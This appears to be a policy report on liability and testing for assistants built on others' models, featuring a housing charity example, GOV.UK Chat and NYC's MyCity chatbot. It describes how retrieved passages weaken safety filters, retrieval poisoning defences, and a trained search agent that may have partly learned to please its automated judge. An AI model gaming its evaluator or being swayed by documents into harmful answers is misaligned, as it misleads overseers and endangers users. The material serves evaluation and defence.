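California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover ordinary builders of retrieval systems and custom GPTs. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers of frontier models. A bank with revenue of $50 billion that builds an assistant on someone else's model falls outside both laws because it trains no such model. Both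 laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so even if they applied, they would do little for a tenant who got a wrong deadline from an assistant.

### What the platform's terms add

Contracts can shift the cost of an error from one party to another. OpenAI's general terms at the start of 2026 made users responsible for their input and warned them not to treat the output as a sole source of truth. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the fees paid in the previous year, whichever was greater, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Organisations also had to cover OpenAI's costs if their use of the service led a third party to sue. Local law can override such clauses, especially for consumers.

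OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Whether housing advice requires a licence depends on the country and the task. A charity that lets its assistant draft court documents with no professional involved may break the policy, and a breach would strengthen OpenAI's position in a dispute.

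In the agreement for business customers, the provider promises to defend them against certain claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but not against claims arising from their own content. The builders whose GPTs contained copyrighted books would therefore bear the risk of claims over those books themselves.

### The case for holding the builder responsible

One argument runs as follows, taking the builder and the organisation it works for as one party:

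1. Whoever offers a system for a purpose should answer for errors that reasonable care would have prevented.
2. The builder chooses the purpose, the documents and the instructions.
3. Reasonable care over those choices would have prevented the system's errors.
4. So the builder should answer for them.

The first two premises are reasonable, and *Moffatt* relies on something like the first. The third is true of the outdated handbook but not of every error. Choosing better leaflets would not stop a model from misreading a correct one, and its refusals can fail even when every document is harmless. The provider may also change the model after the builder has tested it.

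Testing helps a builder find common faults, but rare ones can easily escape it. If a fault affects one question in 500, a test of 300 independent questions will miss it with probability (1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰, or about 55%. A defender of the argument could reply that the builder should still test and keep an unreliable assistant offline, but a small charity can't reasonably be expected to find what the provider missed with far more tests.

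### The case for holding the provider responsible

The opposing argument is that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, a principle the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made familiar in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A provider can fix a fault in its model once for everyone. The fix might cost £1 million, whereas 50,000 builders each spending £200 to work around the fault would spend £10 million in total.

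By the same principle, the charity should answer for errors in the handbook. It can replace a page in five minutes, while the provider would have to follow tenancy law wherever its customers work and read all of their files. The premise that the provider can avoid errors most easily therefore holds for faults in the model but not for faults in the documents. If the provider had to pay for both, it might forbid housing advice altogether, and builders would have less reason to keep their leaflets up to date.

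### The case for holding both responsible

If responsibility is shared, no single party has to answer for every kind of error. The tenant usually can't tell whether the leaflet was wrong or the model misread it, so she should be able to claim her whole loss from the charity whose service she used. The charity should then be able to recover the money from the provider if the model caused the error. The question of recovery hardly arose when Grok posted hateful replies, because xAI was the provider, the platform and the builder at once, but here it determines whether the charity or the provider bears the loss.

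One objection is that claimants will pursue whichever party has the most money, even if its share of the fault was small, and this can happen when the other party is insolvent. But somebody has to bear the loss, and a provider, unlike an injured tenant, can spread it over millions of customers. Requiring proof that the model contributed to the error would limit how often a provider pays for errors caused by somebody else's outdated handbook.

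The more serious objection is that contracts can cancel this sharing of responsibility. Suppose a fault in the model costs 40 tenants £600 each. The charity pays them £24,000 but, under the provider's terms, can recover at most $240, so it bears nearly all of a loss that was supposed to be shared. Sharing responsibility works only if the law restricts liability caps between businesses of very unequal size, as the Product Liability Directive does for clauses that limit liability to the injured person.

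Of the three positions, shared responsibility best fits the possible causes of the wrong deadline, because no single party could have prevented them all. It also requires evidence of which cause produced the error. If the platform deletes or withholds the record of what the model retrieved, the charity can't show that the leaflet was right and the model misread it, and will probably have to bear the £600 itself.

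## How to measure and reduce the added risk

The charity needs a paired test to find out how often its assistant goes wrong and whether the same model would do better without the charity's additions. The test puts the same questions to the underlying model with and without each part of the deployment layer. The record of one conversation can show why the assistant gave a wrong deadline, but it isn't enough to measure the error rate or the effect of the additions.

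### A paired test with 1,000 questions

The charity starts with the ordinary chat, then adds its instructions, its documents and its tools in turn, and asks every question again after each addition. The model and the wording of the questions stay the same throughout, and the people who grade the answers should not know which version produced them.

Suppose the test has 600 ordinary questions about housing, 200 harmful requests (such as tracing a former partner) and 200 harmless requests that sound similar (such as finding a landlord who has vanished with a deposit). The figures below are invented failure counts.

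| Version | Ordinary questions answered wrongly | Harmful requests helped | Harmless requests refused | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 150 | 4 | 10 | 164 |
| With the charity's instructions | 156 | 6 | 24 | 186 |
| With instructions and documents | 72 | 16 | 20 | 108 |
| With instructions, documents and tools | 75 | 22 | 18 | 115 |

The overall failure rate fell from 16.4% to 11.5%, but the share of harmful requests the assistant helped with rose from 2% to 11%. The steps also show where to look for fixes. The instructions made the assistant refuse more harmless requests, and the documents account for 10 of the 18 extra harmful answers.

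The 800 harmless requests are included to detect an assistant that avoids harm only by being unhelpful. An assistant that refused everything would not help with any harmful requests, but it would fail all 800 harmless ones.

Adding the documents removed 113 failures and caused 35 new ones, for a net reduction of 78. The caseworker should read those 35 answers first, because they show where the documents made the model's answers worse.

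The questions that flipped also show whether a change could be due to chance. Suppose the documents caused 12 new failures on harmful requests and removed 2. If the documents made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 only 1.3% of the time, so the documents probably did weaken refusals. If the tools then caused 9 new failures and removed 3, the evidence would be much weaker, because chance produces a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

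With more flips, the charity can calculate a margin of error. If a change causes b new failures and removes c old ones among n questions, the failure rate changes by (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the documents spoiled 18 answers and corrected 102 on the 600 ordinary questions. The failure rate then fell by 14 percentage points, give or take 3.4. If the charity had asked each version a different set of 600 questions, the margin would have been about 4.4 points, because one set might happen to be harder.

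Some answers flip even when nothing in the system has changed. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. Testing should therefore include running one version twice to see how many flips to expect without any change.

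### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the assistant refuses all 200 harmful requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 200 requests, that is 1.5%. To bring the limit below one in 1,000, the charity would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

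GOV.UK Chat is a RAG assistant that answers questions using the British government's website. During two public pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and none succeeded, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). By the same rule, the true success rate could be up to about 0.6%. This limit applies only to attempts like those 508, and a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

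### Why a test expires

A test result applies to the model, instructions and documents that the charity tested, and all three can change. GOV.UK Chat's store holds about 100,000 pages and changes daily, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology department's official record of the system. The expected answers go out of date too. If the law cuts a deadline from 28 days to 14, the correct answer will fail a test that still expects 28. The ODI, a British data institute, therefore plans to regularly update CitizenQuery-UK, its public test set of questions about government services.

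A provider can also replace the model while the instructions and files on top of it stay the same. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it in custom GPTs until 3 April. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPTs on retired models move automatically to the closest GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 equivalent. A builder who had changed no instructions or files therefore had a different system, and any earlier test was out of date.

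Builders have described such changes on OpenAI's forum. In *Custom GPT Actions not triggered on GPT-5.5 Instant*, one reported that a GPT whose instructions required it to fetch financial data before answering did so on GPT-5.3 Instant, but not on the next two Instant models. In *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response*, another reported that a GPT stopped working across turns after the GPT-5.6 rollout, and published a small GPT that reproduced the fault. These individual reports don't show how common the problem is, but rerunning a test would have caught either fault.

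Some builders can compare the old and new models before switching. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that administrators can enable some older models during a transition. A builder using an API can often specify a dated model version, like the one named in GOV.UK Chat's record, but this only postpones the switch. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that developers got six months' notice before OpenAI removed older image models from the API on 1 December 2026.

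The charity should rerun the whole test whenever the model changes and before it moves tenants from its custom GPT to a plugin. When a single leaflet changes, it can rerun the questions that depend on that leaflet and a sample of the rest.

### Safer documents and safer retrieval

Once the charity knows which failures its additions cause, it can choose where to intervene. This report has already described SafeKeep, safety prompts, abstention and permission checks. Other measures act on the documents, the search, the model's input, output or training, or the answer before someone relies on it.

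Choosing better documents is the simplest remedy. The team behind GOV.UK Chat cuts more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000, mainly to exclude personal data. It also ranks current and relevant types of page higher, as the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. The assistant's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over the project, but the team credits its data scientists' work and better underlying models, so the gain from curation alone is unknown. The drawback is that the assistant can't answer from pages the team has removed.

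A retriever can also learn to avoid unsafe passages instead of ranking by relevance alone. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, trained a retriever to rank for relevance and safety together, using a large language model's knowledge of what is unsafe. They tested it on seven datasets with five models and two poisoning attacks. It made the systems substantially more robust, while accuracy and speed remained competitive with other methods. (A different defence against poisoning, published in November 2026, is also called *ShieldRAG* (2026).)

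Neither remedy can solve the problem that An and colleagues found, in which harmless passages led models to answer harmful requests.

### Filters that documents can sway

Filters can catch harmful requests before the model answers, or harmful answers before the user sees them. But most are language models themselves, and retrieved documents can change their output too. To measure this, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* gave five filters the same 6,795 harmful requests with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages, and did the same with about 54,000 answers.

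The passages changed between 3% and 24% of verdicts on the harmful requests, depending on the filter. On average, 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so the filters missed more harmful requests. On 1,569 harmless requests, verdicts changed about as often, but only a third of the changes were for the worse, so the filters raised fewer false alarms. Both results fit a bias toward "safe" verdicts.

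One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. Asking one filter to reason longer lowered its flip rate by only 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five filters, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests were for the worse.

The charity should therefore find out which text its filter checks. A filter that checks only the tenant's question and the assistant's answer avoids this source of error, but it can't detect a malicious instruction in a retrieved page, so the charity needs to check the documents separately.

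Filters can also limit how the rest of a product is designed. GOV.UK Chat checks both questions and answers, and takes 10.7 seconds on average to respond. Users liked a version that showed the answer while the model was still writing it, but adopting it would require redesigning some of the filters.

### Training the agent to search safely

Zhan and colleagues tried to correct the model's behaviour directly with SafeSearch, a training method that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here, the program rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions. For harmful requests, it gave an unsafe answer −1.5 and a safe one between 1 and 4, depending on how helpful it was. It also gave each search query a small reward if the query was safe and a penalty 3.5 times as large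 if it was not.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The three middle columns give the percentage of harmful answers on three test sets, and the last gives the percentage of correct answers to trivia questions.

| System | RRB (919 requests) | StrongREJECT (313) | WildTeaming (500 disguised requests) | Trivia correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
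| Pasted passages | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 48.8% |
| Search agent | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| Agent trained only for accuracy | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| The same, with unsafe searches blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 54.6% |
| The same, with unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% | 55.1% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |

Blocking unsafe searches or removing unsafe documents barely helped, whereas SafeSearch made the agent much safer than even the plain model without reducing trivia accuracy. Part of the gain came from searching less, as the agent searched 21.8% of the time on RRB requests, down from 72.8%. Rewarding safe queries during training also helped. Without that reward, 8.9% of answers to RRB requests were harmful.

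The result has three weaknesses. The safety examples used in training came from the same collection as the WildTeaming test, so the other two test sets are better evidence. The same automated judge scored the agent in both training and testing, so the agent may partly have learned to score well with that judge. Finally, trivia questions would not show whether the agent had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. The charity's own test includes such requests.

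SafeSearch helped a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, less. The agent's rate of harmful answers on RRB fell from 51.4% to 14.3%, but it still answered almost half of the disguised requests harmfully. SafeSearch also changes the model's weights, so providers and builders who can train an open model can use it, but a caseworker configuring a custom GPT can't.

### How much people can check

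Human reviewers can catch mistakes that automated checks miss, but only in the answers they read. Britain's Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, and 9% of the summaries in its pilot were inaccurate or incomplete. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that error rates in live samples were higher than in the pilot. The group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool.

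At the pilot's error rate, 900 of 10,000 summaries would be faulty, and a random check of 0.3% of all the summaries would find about three of the faulty ones. Such checks can help estimate an error rate, but they leave almost all the errors uncorrected.

GOV.UK Chat leaves users to check individual answers, giving them links to the source pages and a reminder to use them. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains why this is a weak safeguard. Some users in earlier tests believed an answer could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others were confident they would spot any mistake. A charity that tenants trust could have the same problem.

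The charity can make better use of its caseworkers' time by choosing which answers they check. If it receives 400 questions a week and 5% concern an eviction, a caseworker could approve those 20 answers before tenants see them. The delay would be a problem for someone with a hearing the next morning, so urgent cases would still need the telephone line.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is an example of the testing a large organisation can do before a launch. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the team began with internal trials in which colleagues tried to break the system, then invited a dozen users and later 1,000. Two public pilots followed, one with 10,136 people on the web and one with 641 in the government's app. The team assessed whether answers were grounded, relevant, accurate, complete, reliable and safe.

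| Measure | Published result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90%, up from 76% | An answer had to meet all the standards of published content |
| Questions within its scope that it answered | 88% | Asking users to clarify ambiguous questions helped |
| Successful attempts to trick it | 0 of 508 | The true rate could be up to about 0.6% |
| Users who found it useful | 73% in the app | The app study had 45 survey responses, a margin of about 13 points |

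If the 90% covers only questions the assistant answered, about 79% of questions within its scope received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The team also says the assistant scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. That comparison helps someone choose between products, but isolating the effect of the documents would require testing the same Claude model without them.

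The assistant became available to users of the government's app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, it had handled more than 15,000 questions and performed as well as it had in the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

Outside testers soon found errors. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by a group that campaigns for taxpayers on low incomes, reports how the assistant answered common tax questions that May. Asked about giving a house to a sister, it said that no capital gains tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they did not need to repay a winter heating payment, although that depends on total income. It then suggested checking this, but a hurried reader might not read past the "No".

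LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though the sample was much smaller. The charity should likewise report its results on evictions separately from those on opening hours.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that following its advice would lead businesses to break the law, for example by taking a cut of employees' tips. Their examples don't show how often the chatbot made such serious errors.

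The city kept the chatbot online, and Mayor Eric Adams defended that decision while conceding that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas", according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, said the city was releasing unproven software without oversight and called this approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's piece of the same title.

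The city later improved some answers, warned users not to treat them as legal advice, and appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the reporters' findings. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had presented the closure as a way to save money and put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars. StateScoop reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000.

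Like MyCity, GOV.UK Chat makes mistakes and warns its users. But its team measured its accuracy in pilots and published the results before opening it to everyone, whereas reporters exposed MyCity's errors after business owners had been using it for months. The charity could set a limit before launch, such as two wrong eviction deadlines in 200 test questions, and name the person who must take the assistant offline if a later test exceeds that limit.
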